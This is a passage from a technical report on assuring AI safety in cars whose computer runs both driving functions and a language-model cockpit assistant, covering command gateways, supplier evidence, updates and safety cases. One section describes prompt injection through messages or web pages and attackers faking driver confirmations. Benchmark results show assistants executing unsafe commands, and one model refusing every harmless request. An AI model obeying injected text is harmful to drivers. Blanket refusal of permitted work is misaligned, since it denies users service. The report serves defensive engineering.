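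The three best models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, chose the correct response in 83% to 89% of scenarios. Of the 161 commands that they should not have executed immediately, each model executed two or three. They were less reliable when they should have left a command to the driver's own controls, choosing correctly in 65% to 85% of those cases. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but this test could not show that they are safe enough, because even a model with no errors in 161 independent cases could have a true error rate of nearly 2%.

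Better instructions help only to a limited extent. When Afroze and colleagues gave a small model general advice about vehicle safety, it executed nothing it shouldn't have but refused all 41 harmless commands. With detailed rules, it refused 17 of the 41 and wrongly executed six others. The researchers conclude that a separate layer must check permissions and the vehicle's state before any command takes effect.

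The case against direct access is even clearer for steering. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sets out a safety argument for language models in vehicles and tests it on steering with a language model. The experiment exposed gaps in the assurance.

### A gateway outside the model

The proposer-and-checker pattern works well here because the checker needs only a list of services and a few reliable signals, such as vehicle speed, and no road perception. The assistant proposes a command in a fixed format, and a small gateway program in the driving partition either passes it on or blocks it.

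| Request | Possible rule in the gateway |
|---|---|
| Set the temperature | Allow between 16 and 28 °C |
| Switch off the windscreen heating | Allow only if the glass is dry and warm enough |
| Unlock the doors | Allow only at standstill and after confirmation |
| Switch off lane assistance | Reject; the driver has to use the normal control |
| Brake, steer or change the emergency-braking settings | Not on the list |

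The gateway uses an allow-list, so it rejects every service that engineers have not explicitly permitted. A list of forbidden services would be riskier, because an update could add a service that engineers forgot to forbid. For each permitted service, the gateway also checks that the values are within range.

State conditions have to use signals from the vehicle itself. If the assistant reports that the car is parked, the gateway should ignore this and read the wheel speed. It has to check the speed again just before it carries out the command, since the car may have started moving while the driver was confirming the command.

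When a command needs the driver's confirmation, the gateway should write the message from the actual command, such as "Unlock all doors?". If the assistant wrote it, the message could describe a different action from the one the assistant was about to take. Drivers also get used to pressing "yes", so a carmaker should reserve confirmation for commands that matter and should not use it to permit actions that are always unsafe.

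*Policy as Code* (2026), an entry to the competition for CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, puts fixed rules into the ordinary code of the benchmark's services, so applying them does not depend on the model. According to the paper, CAR-bench has 58 services, 19 rules and 254 public tasks.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a program that checks each command an AI assistant proposes against the state the car would be in afterwards. One rule requires that windows open by more than 20% close when the air conditioning comes on. If the assistant proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the program finds the open windows and returns the missing commands to close them. This check can catch commands that are harmless alone but not in combination.

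The program solved 16 of 30 tasks in all three attempts, compared with 15 for the organisers' simple assistant. It did best on tasks where code could look up a fact, and worst on those where it had to judge whether the driver's request was ambiguous. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, probably because the model had to revise its drafts. At 100 km/h, a car travels over 500 m in that time. A gateway that only accepts or rejects commands would need no further model calls.

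Two of the program's features would be unsuitable for a safety gateway. It uses a language model to translate the written policy into rules, so a mistranslation could remove a protection. It also continues without a fixed check if that check crashes. A safety gateway should reject the command when a check fails, although continuing is sensible in a competition where blocked commands lose points.

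Assistants are also improving quickly. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the share of CAR-bench tasks that an assistant based on GPT-5.5 solved in all three attempts from 59.9% to 94.5%. This makes the assistant far more useful, and the gateway will have to intervene less often. The gateway is still needed, however, because about one task in 18 failed at least once.

### Attacks through the cockpit

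An attacker can try to use the assistant's permissions without breaking any partition. Assistants read text from outside the car, such as messages, calendar entries and web pages. A language model does not reliably distinguish information from instructions, so malicious text could lead the assistant to request something the driver never asked for. Training reduces this risk but does not remove it, so the gateway has to treat every request as if an attacker might have written it.

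Attackers could also take over other connected software, such as a phone app, a supplier's online service or the cockpit's operating system. An attacker who controls the cockpit's operating system can bypass the assistant and send commands directly, so the gateway must apply the same rules whichever program sends the request. The attacker could also fake the driver's "yes" on the touchscreen. For commands that could endanger people, a physical button connected directly to the driving side is a safer way to confirm.

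False data from the cockpit can be as harmful as a forbidden command. If the driving functions take speed limits or a route from the cockpit, for example, false data could make the car drive too fast. The driving side should compare such data with its own cameras and maps, and use the lower speed if they disagree. A driving model that accepts spoken instructions needs a similar restriction. The gateway can translate "take the next exit" into one of a few fixed commands, so that free text from the cockpit never reaches the model that plans the path.

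Even with these rules, an attacker who controls the whole cockpit can do whatever the allow-list permits, which may include distracting the driver with loud music or sudden display changes. The gateway can limit how often settings change and how loud the sound gets while the car is moving. Engineers should review the list assuming that someone will use every permitted service at the worst possible moment, and remove any service whose misuse could cause a crash. The carmaker also needs cybersecurity approval for these connections.

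## Supplier evidence and software updates

A gateway can block a dangerous command only if the hypervisor, operating system and chip beneath it work as their suppliers describe. The carmaker buys most of these parts and can't inspect all of them, so its safety argument depends on other companies' evidence. That evidence usually applies to one version under stated conditions, and a software update can change the version or the conditions.

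### Parts developed without a known vehicle

A chipmaker doesn't know which cars will use a new chip or what the chip will do in them. Suppliers therefore develop many parts as safety elements out of context. They assume a set of safety requirements for each part, develop the part to meet them, and list the assumptions of use in a safety manual.

Texas Instruments' *Safety Element Out of Context* (2023) assumes that an external device, such as a power-supply chip with a watchdog, can detect when a covered processor stops responding. The manual also recommends diagnostics, and the integrator (the company that combines the parts) can choose which to use. Two carmakers using the same chip can therefore have different rates of undetected failures.

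The carmaker is often the integrator of a central computer. It has to compare the requirements each supplier assumed with those of the real vehicle and resolve any differences.

### How a software change can void a hardware analysis

A clock generator times a chip's circuits, so a wrong signal can stop or corrupt everything on the chip. Microchip's *Safety Applications* assumes that the company's ZLA30279 generator clocks a system-on-chip that runs infotainment, a simple cockpit, a gateway and central server functions.

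The safety of this arrangement depends partly on software. According to Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements*, the generator should have a data connection to a system-on-chip that reads its status. Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements* requires the integrator's own code to monitor the status registers, act on faults and return to a safe state.

Suppose the clock generator fails dangerously at a rate of 100 FIT (100 failures per billion hours), and the monitoring code detects 95% of these failures, leaving 5 FIT undetected. A later update moves the monitoring code to a partition that cannot reach the data connection, so the code no longer detects any of them. The clock generator is unchanged, but the undetected rate is now 100 FIT, ten times the total ASIL D limit. An ordinary test drive would not reveal the problem, because the monitoring only matters when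 the clock fails.

An integrator that cannot meet an assumption can show that another measure works about as well, or that the issue is irrelevant to its application. If it can show neither, it has to estimate how much the failure rate rises and the fault metrics fall. Microchip warns that otherwise the failure analysis it supplies with the chip "is not valid".

### What current certificates cover

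NVIDIA (2025) and Red Hat advertise safety assessments of their vehicle software, and NVIDIA's hypervisor also has a security certificate. The scopes of the assessments and the certificate differ considerably.

| Evidence | Product or process | Assessor | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria security certificate, February 2026 | DriveOS hypervisor 6.0.9.3.1 on Orin | SGS Brightsight, with TrustCB as certifier | No full timing isolation or guarantee of availability |
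| ISO 26262 conformity up to ASIL D, announced January 2025 | DriveOS 6.0 | TÜV SÜD, according to NVIDIA | Certificate still pending at the announcement |
| ISO/SAE 21434 certificate, announced January 2025 | NVIDIA's engineering processes | TÜV SÜD | Covers how NVIDIA works, not a particular release |
| ISO 26262 ASIL B certificate, announced May 2025 | Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System on the Renesas R-Car S4 | exida | Assumed uses and listed hardware only |

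TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, published the result of evaluating NVIDIA's hypervisor under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) states that the evaluators repeated NVIDIA's complete test plan and found no exploitable vulnerability in three weeks of penetration tests. The result applies only to version 6.0.9.3.1.

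The security target, which defines what the evaluators examined, describes how the hypervisor keeps virtual machines out of each other's memory, but states that the hypervisor "does not fully guarantee temporal isolation" beyond normal time slicing and scheduling (NVIDIA, 2025). In the running example, this kind of evidence would help show that the assistant cannot overwrite the object list, but would not show that the camera network finishes on time.

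NVIDIA also assumes that the hardware works and resists tampering, and that the boot firmware is trustworthy. The integrator has to check that the hardware is compatible and follow NVIDIA's integration guidelines. Brown's report states that the hypervisor's own functions counter every threat the evaluation revealed, but according to an editing note left in the text, that sentence should stay only if no outside assumptions or policies help to counter threats. NVIDIA's security target describes threats that the hypervisor and its environment address together, so a carmaker should take the scope from that document.

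NVIDIA states that Thor meets the requirements of ISO 26262, but a carmaker that wants to rely on this needs the assessor's certificate for the exact chip and software release. Thor runs DriveOS 7, so a certificate for DriveOS 6 on Orin would not cover it. TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, so that assessment is not ISO 26262 evidence for DriveOS.

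In a January 2025 announcement on exida's website, Red Hat (2025) reported certification of the subsystems that support mixed criticality in its system. Certification of the operating system followed in May, and an exida director confirmed the ASIL B result in Red Hat's announcement. Red Hat's product page marks only the Renesas R-Car S4 as within the safety scope. The page lists Qualcomm's SA8775 as supported hardware without that label, and does not list the D19's SA8797P.

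The certified parts include memory management, process scheduling, networking, the drivers in Red Hat's kernel and some standard library functions. Safety-critical programs must use these parts and a qualified compiler. Carmakers must also install Red Hat's signed packages instead of building the system from source. A carmaker that urgently needs a kernel fix therefore has to wait for Red Hat or leave the certified configuration.

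Red Hat gives the full safety documents only to customers. CentOS's public documentation, *Mixed criticality concepts and design*, mentions that the safety documents impose limitations and additional activities, but outsiders cannot judge how demanding these are. For ASIL D, the same documentation shows a different operating system in a separate virtual machine.

Linux is expensive to assess by traditional methods. NVIDIA (2025) estimated in conference slides that qualifying 1.8 million lines of the kernel, about 5% of one version, to ASIL B would take 1,226 engineers a year and cost $300 million. Repeating that work for every update would be impractical. Red Hat instead uses a tailored process for existing open-source software, and other projects rely heavily on external monitors.

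### Dividing the work

Under ISO 26262, companies that share safety work record how they divide it in a development interface agreement. A central computer needs several of these agreements. For each activity, an agreement lists the company that does it, the company that reviews it and the documents they exchange.

| Company | Typical contribution | Work left to the carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Chip, failure analysis, safety manual | Connect and use the monitors that the analysis assumes |
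| Supplier of the hypervisor or operating system | Software, list of safe functions, known defects | Configure the partitions and test on the real hardware |
| Model developer | Trained network, test results, description of the training data | Test with the car's own camera, chip and roads |
| Cockpit supplier | Assistant and its resource needs | Limit its memory traffic and commands |

*SW-platform Assumptions*, a draft document from the open-source vehicle software platform Eclipse S-CORE, sets out three levels of duties for suppliers of outside software. At the lowest level, the supplier provides only an integration manual, a contact point and a way to report bugs, with no guarantee of fixes. At the highest level, which is meant to allow certification, the supplier must also provide assumptions of use, a list of safe functions and reports on safety-related defects.

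The integrator has to run S-CORE's tests on its own combination of operating system, hypervisor and hardware, or argue that other tests are equivalent. S-CORE provides its integration tests for demonstration only, so the integrator also has to judge whether they are correct and complete, and add any that are missing.

Two supplier agreements can easily leave timing uncovered. S-CORE requires the operating system to isolate the memory of different processes but leaves timing isolation optional. NVIDIA's hypervisor does not fully guarantee timing isolation either. A carmaker that combined the two could have valid evidence from both suppliers and still lack a timing guarantee. The agreements should therefore name the company that measures delays with every program running. This will usually be the carmaker, because no supplier has all the programs.

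### When the carmaker cannot see the training data

Model developers often keep their training images secret for commercial or privacy reasons. A developer may also have started from another company's pretrained model without ever seeing the data used to train it. The carmaker can still test the network, but some claims are hard to support with tests alone.

Some of the carmaker's test pictures may have been in the training data, which would make the results look too good. The carmaker can avoid this by collecting the test pictures after the developer has delivered the network.

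Performance on rare groups is harder to establish by testing. Suppose the network detects all 3,000 pedestrians in an independent test. We can then be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians like those in the test. But if only 30 of them use wheelchairs, we can only be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of wheelchair users. Someone with access to the training data could quickly check whether it contains any wheelchair users.

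An independent assessor could inspect the data at the developer's premises, check the labels on random samples, and confirm how many pedestrians of each kind the data contains. The contract could also require the developer to archive the data for accident investigations and to announce every change to the data or the training method. A cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset can later prove that the archived copy matches the original, but it does not measure the quality of the pictures.

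If the developer refuses all of this, the carmaker can rely only on its own tests and the checks around the network. It should then collect more test data for rare groups and give the network less authority over the brakes.

### Tracing the effects of a change

Suppose the carmaker wants to replace the cockpit assistant's 8-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one. The update may look harmless because the assistant is QM software and its permissions stay the same.

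At 4 bits per parameter, the new model reads about 7 GB from memory for each token, compared with 4 GB before. At 20 tokens a second, its traffic rises from 80 to 140 GB per second, about half of Thor's maximum. The camera network needs 20 ms per picture when it runs alone. Suppose 14 ms of this is computing and 6 ms is waiting for memory. If the old assistant doubles the waiting time and the new one multiplies it by 3.5, the running times are:

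old assistant: 14 + 2 × 6 = 26 ms

new assistant: 14 + 3.5 × 6 = 35 ms

The network now misses its 33 ms deadline, although nobody has changed a single bit of the braking software.

Engineers find such effects through an impact analysis. They first record every difference between the releases, including compilers, drivers and settings. They then trace each difference to the safety claims that depend on it. The table gives typical results.

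| Change | Evidence to check again |
|---|---|
| Larger cockpit assistant | Running times of the driving functions, memory limits, heat, gateway tests |
| Retrained camera network | Missed and false detections, running time, thresholds in the tracking program, runtime monitors |
| Hypervisor or kernel patch | Separation of memory, delays, version named in the certificate |
| New compiler or accelerator driver | The network's outputs and running time on the target chip |
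| New permission for the assistant | Hazard analysis, gateway rules, cybersecurity analysis |

Under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates, the carmaker also has to establish whether the change affects the vehicle's approval.

System design can make the analysis easier. NVIDIA's hypervisor fixes each virtual machine's access to communication channels before the machine starts, and changing that access requires updating the whole DriveOS installation. A new assistant therefore cannot gain a channel to the driving partition unnoticed. The hypervisor provides no comparable protection against the extra memory traffic.

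The carmaker then retests the combinations of hardware and software that customers have. Three chip variants, two cameras and four language versions of the assistant make 24 combinations. Engineers can leave some out if the impact analysis shows that the differences between them do not affect the result, for example when two language versions use the same model.

### Why a retrained network may get worse

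Training adjusts millions of parameters to reduce the average error across the training pictures. No parameter is used for only one kind of road user, so a change that helps the network find cyclists in rain can make it miss children at dusk. Even retraining on the same data can produce different mistakes, because training usually starts from random parameter values and uses the pictures in random order.

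Suppose the old network misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the retrained one misses 80. The new network finds 70 that the old one missed, but misses 50 that the old one found. If most of those 50 are children, the update would be hard to defend despite the better total. The improvement is also uncertain. If each of the 120 changed results were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the numbers of gains and losses would differ by at least 20 about 8% of the time.

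A better network can also make the whole function worse. Suppose the old network gives distant pedestrians a score of 0.6 and background objects 0.4, while the new one gives them 0.45 and 0.1. The new scores separate the two groups more clearly, but the tracking program still accepts only objects that score above 0.5, so it discards the pedestrians. Engineers have to set the threshold again and refit any runtime monitor that uses values from inside the network, like the one Yatbaz and colleagues tested.

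Many developers keep a regression set of scenes that every new version must handle. It should include past failures and situations from the field. If a new network passes 500 independent scenes that the old one also passed, the carmaker can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.6% of similar scenes. Regression testing is an easy way to stop known failures from returning. It provides much weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, and the set loses its value as a test if developers train on the same scenes.

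### Release, monitoring and rollback

Vehicle computers can store two copies of the system software. The computer installs an update in the inactive copy while it runs the active one, and switches to the updated copy at the next start. If the updated copy fails its start-up checks, the computer returns to the old one. Red Hat's system supports this arrangement, known as A/B partitioning.

Rollback has its own risks. Red Hat also offers rollback protection, a security measure against attackers who try to reinstall an old version with known weaknesses. A carmaker that uses both rollback and rollback protection has to decide which earlier versions are still secure enough to return to. Parts that changed together must be rolled back together. If an update changes the format of braking requests in both the central computer and the brakes' control unit, and only the computer returns to its old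 version, the control unit may reject every request.

In a staged release, the carmaker sends the update to a small group of cars before the rest. This works well for frequent faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose an update causes one unwanted braking event per 100,000 hours of driving. If 1,000 cars each drive an hour a day for two weeks, they accumulate 14,000 hours, and the chance of seeing at least one such event is 13%. If the update then goes to a million cars driven the same amount, the fault will occur about ten times a day.

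During each stage, cars can report late pictures, restarts, interventions by the checker, and automatic braking that the driver overrode with the accelerator. Engineers should compare these reports with reports from similar cars that have not yet received the update. Otherwise they could mistake the effects of the first snowfall for a software fault. Missed pedestrians are harder to find because the network doesn't report them. The most useful sign is probably a driver braking hard when the network has not requested braking.

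Old software versions can remain on the road for a long time, even when the update is a safety fix. In a Chrysler recall for software that may cause a loss of drive power, 565 of 790 vehicles had the remedy about eight months after owner notification began, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V665* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V235* (2026) reports that 1,507 of 1,589 vehicles had the remedy after a year in a Hyundai recall for a software error that reduced braking performance. The carmaker therefore has to keep monitoring old versions and test the upgrade from each one.

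### A braking fault after a comfort change

In 2025, Volvo recalled plug-in hybrid and electric cars that could completely lose their brakes while going downhill. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reported one serious incident and urged owners to install an over-the-air fix immediately. Drivers were to avoid the "B" and "One Pedal Drive" modes until they had the fix. Dealers had been installing the faulty software, version 3.5.14, since April. CBT News reports that the defect may stem from one of that version's improvements, a softer brake pedal just after the driver starts the car.

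The suspected cause is a change to the braking behaviour itself, so the recall is not evidence that programs on a shared chip interfered with one another. It is relevant to central computing because a change made for comfort may have disabled a safety function in one driving situation. Start-up checks would probably not detect such a fault, so automatic rollback would leave the faulty version in place. A central computer makes it easier to bundle such changes into one release and send them to a whole fleet, but it also makes the repair faster to deliver.

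Other carmakers have had similar problems. Car Dealership Guy, a trade newsletter, reports that General Motors is recalling 67,380 electric vehicles over software that can briefly cut braking at low speeds. *Software Recall Statistics*, from the consultancy AutoSoftToday, counts 232 software recalls in 2025, affecting nearly 18 million vehicles, and gives a rework rate of 13.4% for fixes that had to be redone. These figures depend on how AutoSoftToday classifies recalls, but they are a good reason to test a fix as thoroughly as any other change.

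### Reducing the rework

A resource contract limits the resources a program may use, such as memory bandwidth, storage and accelerator time. The carmaker can then test the braking function alongside an artificial program that uses the full allowance, instead of alongside one particular assistant. Later assistants need only stay within the contract. With a memory-bandwidth limit of 80 GB per second, the 14-billion-parameter model would produce about 11 tokens a second instead of 20, but the timing evidence for braking could remain valid.

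The contract has to cover everything that can cause a delay. A bandwidth limit alone would permit the single-bank traffic that Sullivan and colleagues tested and the sleeping kernel that Elvinger and colleagues used to block registers. The artificial program therefore has to try different access patterns. The hardware or system software has to enforce the limits because a faulty assistant may exceed them.

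Fixed budgets have some experimental support. Zhang and Ma's byte budget for the language model kept most tasks on time, but results still arrived late too often for emergency braking to rely on the budget without further protection. Predicting the slowdown from a new model's structure is less reliable, and Liu and colleagues' predictor made large errors on unfamiliar language models. A carmaker should therefore run a short timing test after each update, even if the new assistant stays within its budget.

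A carmaker can test a retrained camera network in a silent trial, in which the network runs in customers' cars without controlling the brakes. If 10,000 cars run it for an hour a day, they accumulate 300,000 hours in 30 days. If the network makes no unwanted braking requests in that time, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours. Carmakers publish little about how many faults such trials catch, so the case for them is based mainly on calculations like this one.

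The trial can disturb the function it is meant to improve. Two networks that each need 20 ms take 40 ms per picture, but only 33 ms are available. If the new network processes only every second picture, the two need 60 of every 66 ms, which leaves almost no margin for interference from the assistant. Cars with a second accelerator can run the trial more safely. Other cars can save short clips when the driver brakes hard and process them after parking. These clips help find missed pedestrians, but they cannot be used to measure the rate of unwanted braking because they omit most of the drive.

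## Building the safety case for the whole computer

Test results, supplier certificates, delay measurements and fleet reports each support part of the claim that emergency braking is safe on a shared computer. A safety case joins them into one structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

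Each company's contribution to this argument can be sound and the car still unsafe, if nobody has checked that the contributions fit together.

### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the camera network misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in daylight". Evidence is something other people can check, such as the log of a test in which the network detected all 3,000 pedestrians. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here it combines a statistical rule with the assumption that the 3,000 pedestrians resemble those the car will meet. The context specifies the version of the network, the range of speeds and what counts as daylight. If the carmaker fits a different camera, the context changes and the claim needs new support, even though the test log is the same.

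A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, for example a second test in which the network missed 10 of 1,000 pedestrians. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the developer had trained the network on the same 3,000 pedestrians, the claim might still be true, but the test would no longer support it. Defeaters can also be wrong. The carmaker can remove this doubt if it can show that it collected the test pictures after the developer delivered the network.

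Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. Hawkins recommends keeping the main tree for risk, meaning the causes of each hazard and the measures against them. Reasons to trust the evidence, such as the training of the people who labelled the pictures, go into separate confidence arguments. Conditions that must hold in use, such as owners installing updates, go into operational arguments. Mixing these together makes it hard for readers to see why the system should be safe.

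### Guidance and requirements

Four documents describe what a safety case for AI in vehicles should contain. Only two of them apply directly to the running example.

| Document | Status | What it asks of the argument | Fit with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Guidance, with requirements for companies that claim conformity | An argument specific to the project for the AI elements, with periodic re-evaluation in use | Direct |
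| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Guidance and requirements | A safety case for a whole automated driving system, from design to operation | By analogy |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Requirements for the contents of a safety case, without pass marks | Claims, evidence and reasoning for the vehicle, its surroundings and the company's processes, plus an independent assessment | By analogy |
| AMLAS (2021) | Guidance only | Linked argument patterns for one machine-learning component | Direct, but only for the camera network |

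ISO describes the purpose of ISO/PAS 8800 as guidance, but a company must fulfil the clauses worded with "shall" to claim conformity. According to Hawkins's list in the stop-sign example, these clauses require engineers to give every test of an AI component a pass/fail criterion and to fulfil ISO 26262 for hardware faults and ordinary software errors. The document's example argument is in an informative annex, so carmakers may structure theirs differently. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to other standards.

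ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2025), combines requirements with annexes of example solutions that ISO marks as informative. It covers only automation levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions but can prompt the driver to take over, and at level 4 it needs no driver within its operational design domain. Emergency braking with an attentive driver is below level 3 and therefore outside the document's scope. The document is likely to change, because ISO has listed it for revision since December 2025.

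UL 4600, a US standard, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, according to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023). UL explains that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk. Its scope statement, in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, so a carmaker could meet all of them and still have a weak argument. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using the two documents together, with UL 4600 for the structure of the claims and ISO/TS 5083 for design, testing and risk criteria. The draft UN rules explained in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026)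 also rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on fixed pass marks.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divides the assurance work into six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the trained model, and provides an argument pattern for each. It uses "shall" for required steps, but the document as a whole is guidance. AMLAS starts from the explicit assumption that the vehicle's safety engineers have given the component the right requirements, which somebody else has to support.

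### A numbered argument for the running example

The top claim is that automatic emergency braking poses no unreasonable risk when it runs on the computer it shares with the cockpit assistant. The claim's context includes the car model, the software release, the operational design domain and an attentive driver who remains responsible. It also includes the carmaker's limits for two hazards, missed pedestrians and unwanted braking.

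In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) identified the same two hazards for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. They rated missed pedestrians as easier to control than full braking when no pedestrian is there, because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has no chance to counteract full braking.

Five numbered claims support the top claim:

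| Branch | Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who produces it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learned component | The camera network's missed and false detections stay within their limits throughout the operational design domain | Tests on new pictures, weighted by how often each condition occurs; inspection of the training data | Model developer; the carmaker repeats the tests with its own camera | The developer trained the network on the test pictures, or the data contain no wheelchair users |
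| 2. Platform | The computer gives each driving program its memory and computing time, and detects dangerous hardware faults | Failure analysis of the chip, hypervisor certificate, measured delays | Chipmaker and software suppliers; the carmaker measures the delays | A cockpit program delays the camera network beyond its limit |
| 3. Interaction | The camera network stays within its limits on this chip, beside all the other programs | Recordings of pedestrians played through the vehicle's computer while the assistant uses its full allowance | Carmaker | Too few detections arrive in time, although the network and the platform pass their own tests |
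| 4. Runtime checks | The checks limit the harm from remaining errors and rarely intervene without reason | Deliberately injected errors, track tests, false alarms counted in silent trials | Carmaker and the supplier of the brakes' control unit | The checker overlooks the same pedestrians as the camera network |
| 5. Change | The other four claims stay true after every update and as traffic changes | Impact analyses, repeated tests, fleet reports | Carmaker, with notices of changes from its suppliers | Customers' cars run a combination of versions that nobody has tested |

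A full case would also need a branch on attacks. UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves most of the details to other standards.

Carmakers can start several branches of the safety case from published templates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers templates for safety requirements, hazard analysis, a sensor that uses machine learning, a safety monitor and changes over time. None of them specifically addresses how a trained network interacts with a shared computer.

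### The gap between model and platform evidence

The evidence for the network usually doesn't cover the platform it runs on. Hawkins's stop-sign example assumes that other work has dealt with hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform. AMLAS goes slightly further by including the claim that the test computer sufficiently represents the one in the vehicle, but it gives no pattern for supporting that claim. Hawkins and colleagues also advise checking whether the target hardware is suitable. They give the example of a vehicle control loop whose worst-case running time must stay within its limit, but nobody can reliably calculate that time for a GPU.

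Evidence for the platform has the opposite weakness, because it holds only for a defined workload. A chipmaker can measure how much two test programs slow each other down before it knows which camera network and assistant the carmaker will install, but the result may not apply to them. The chipmaker can also estimate how often a bit flips in the accelerator, but not how often a flip makes the camera network miss a pedestrian.

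*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Bloomfield and Rushby, suggests a way to find such gaps. It treats a safety argument as an approximation to a proof, in which the conclusion must be true whenever all the supporting claims are. Even if the network meets its limits on every test picture and the platform behaves exactly as its suppliers promise, emergency braking can still fail in several ways. Each of these shows that the argument is missing a claim.

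| How braking can fail | Claim that closes the gap |
|---|---|
| The compiled network gives a pedestrian a lower score than the tested version did | 3.1 The network detects the same objects on the vehicle's chip as in its tests, within stated tolerances |
| Some pictures arrive late while the network misses the pedestrian in others | 3.2 In every approach to a pedestrian, enough correct detections arrive in time |
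| The camera network or the assistant needs more memory bandwidth than the programs in the platform tests | 3.3 Every released combination of programs stays within the tested workload |
| A hardware fault removes a pedestrian from the results without raising an alarm | 3.4 The rate of such faults stays within the hardware target for emergency braking |
| A runtime check rejects a real pedestrian | 3.5 The network and its checks together stay within the limits for missed pedestrians and unwanted braking |

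The carmaker can support claim 3.1 by comparing outputs on the target chip, and claim 3.3 with an enforced resource contract. Both need data that the carmaker already has or can collect alone. The other three claims need numbers from both sides of the gap.

### How many pictures the car can lose

Suppose the camera network can recognise pedestrians from 20 m away and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 9 m/s², it needs 10.7 m to stop. It covers another 2.8 m in the 0.2 seconds that the computer needs to process the last picture and the brakes need to build up force. The remaining distance is

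20 − 10.7 − 2.8 = 6.5 m

The car covers this distance in 0.47 seconds, during which the camera takes 14 pictures. If the tracking program requests braking after five detections, the car can lose nine of the 14 pictures and still stop in time.

Each team could easily assign the whole of this margin to its own errors. The model developer might accept up to nine misses in 14 pictures, assuming that every result arrives on time. The platform team might accept up to nine late results, assuming that the network never misses anyone. If the network then misses the pedestrian in six pictures and four other results arrive late, only four detections remain and the car brakes too late, even though both teams are well within their own limits.

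The carmaker therefore has to divide the nine pictures between the network and the platform, for example six for the network and three for the platform. Engineers can then test Claim 3.2 by checking that the platform delays or drops at most three of any 14 consecutive pictures, and that the network misses the pedestrian in at most six pictures during any approach from 20 m.

A limit on the average loss rate does not give the same protection. A 2% limit would let the platform lose 36 pictures a minute. These losses hardly matter if they are evenly spaced, because no group of 14 consecutive pictures contains more than one, but if they come in a single burst, the car receives no results for 1.2 seconds and travels almost 17 m in that time.

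Delays and misses may also have a common cause. In a busy shopping street, people hide one another from the camera, the tracking program has more objects to follow, and passengers are more likely to ask the assistant for a restaurant or a parking space. Delay figures averaged over motorway driving would underestimate the delays in the places where emergency braking matters most. The recordings for the interaction branch should therefore include busy streets, and engineers can deliberately drop additional pictures to find out how much margin is left.

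SMIRK's safety case provides part of what a safety case for the whole computer needs. Borg and colleagues set a limit on missed pedestrians in runs of five consecutive pictures, which is much better than a limit on single pictures because it counts misses that come together. They also measured the network's running time, which had a median of 22.0 ms and a maximum of 51.6 ms, well within the 100 ms that SMIRK allows at 10 pictures a second. At 30 pictures a second, the maximum would exceed the 33 ms available. These times come from a simulator setup, not a vehicle chip, and the safety case does not cover how SMIRK would coexist with other driver-assistance functions.

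### Faults and checks across the gap

For claim 3.4, engineers multiply three numbers:

dangerous rate = fault rate × share that changes a detection × share that no check catches

Suppose transient faults that change a detection occur at about 3 FIT, as in the earlier example of masking. If the checks catch half of those, the dangerous rate is 1.5 FIT. The underlying fault rate comes from the chipmaker, the share of faults that change a detection comes from tests of the network, and the share caught comes from tests of the carmaker's checks, so no company can calculate the dangerous rate from its own evidence alone.

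Claim 3.5 matters because a check can improve one metric and worsen another. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects objects unlike those in the training data, to prevent braking for cones and other shapes. Borg and colleagues measured the detector's effect using more than 200,000 synthetic verification images.

| Result on the verification pictures | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
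| False detections per picture, up to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, up to 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK exceeds its limit for false detections without the detector. Adding the detector lets it meet its limits for both false detections and missed pedestrians, but it then misses almost 18 times as many pedestrians. The carmaker has to measure both with everything switched on, because taking the missed pedestrians from tests of the network alone and the false detections from tests with the detector would combine results from two different systems.

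### Confirmation bias and paperwork

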